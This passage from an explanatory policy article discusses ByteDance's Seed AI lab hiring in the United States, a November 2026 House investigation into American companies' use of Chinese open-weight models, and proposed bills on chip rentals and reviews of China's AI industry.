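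It is less clear how much the loss would hurt. China now has more top AI researchers than the United States, and Moolenaar's own committee accepts that China has some of the world's best AI engineers. Many of Seed's American postings are open to people with little experience, who have few secrets to bring. The security argument is much stronger for someone who has just spent five years training OpenAI's largest models than for a new PhD, but a general ban would cover both. Trade secret law and narrower export controls at least target sensitive knowledge, although they are hard to enforce.

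Another argument is about fairness. Bloomberg noted that Chinese AI products are sometimes available in the United States while China blocks their American rivals. That is a good reason to complain about market access, but it doesn't show that American researchers are better off with fewer possible employers.

### The November 2026 report and the bills

On 20 November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They announced the results in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Investigators requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

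The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) compares these models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. A model can be even harder to trace, because a company can download it, adapt it and sell it under another name. The committees also accuse leading Chinese developers of using false accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

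ByteDance is not an obvious target of the investigation. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen and that Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. ByteDance makes neither model, and its managers say they refuse to train on rivals' answers, the practice the committees condemn most strongly.

The committees' finding most relevant to Seed's recruitment was that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. That averages about $83 million per lab, more than twice the base pay of 100 Seed researchers at the midpoint of the April range. Work on "international data" inside ByteDance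 could serve the same purpose as these contracts. If Congress restricted the contractors but not the employees, a Chinese company would have a reason to move more of the work into its own American offices.

The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, records of which AI models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). None of these three would stop ByteDance from hiring, but they would make it harder to sell the resulting models to American customers. Maxwell, citing Reuters, reports that the Trump administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

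Another proposal, a House draft bill, would add scrutiny but no new restrictions. It would require the State Department to assess China's AI industry within 180 days and identify "specific AI leaders", according to Dang, in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*. ByteDance would be an obvious subject because of its size. An official profile could make some American researchers reluctant to work there, even if the job remained legal.

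The proposal with the clearest effect on the San Jose lab comes from an earlier 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. It would require cloud companies in the United States to get a licence before giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips. The November chip rule does not seem to go that far. The report's summary recommends no limits on hiring, so ByteDance could still employ researchers in San Jose, but renting advanced chips for them, even in the same city, might require the government's permission.

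The committee also supports the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
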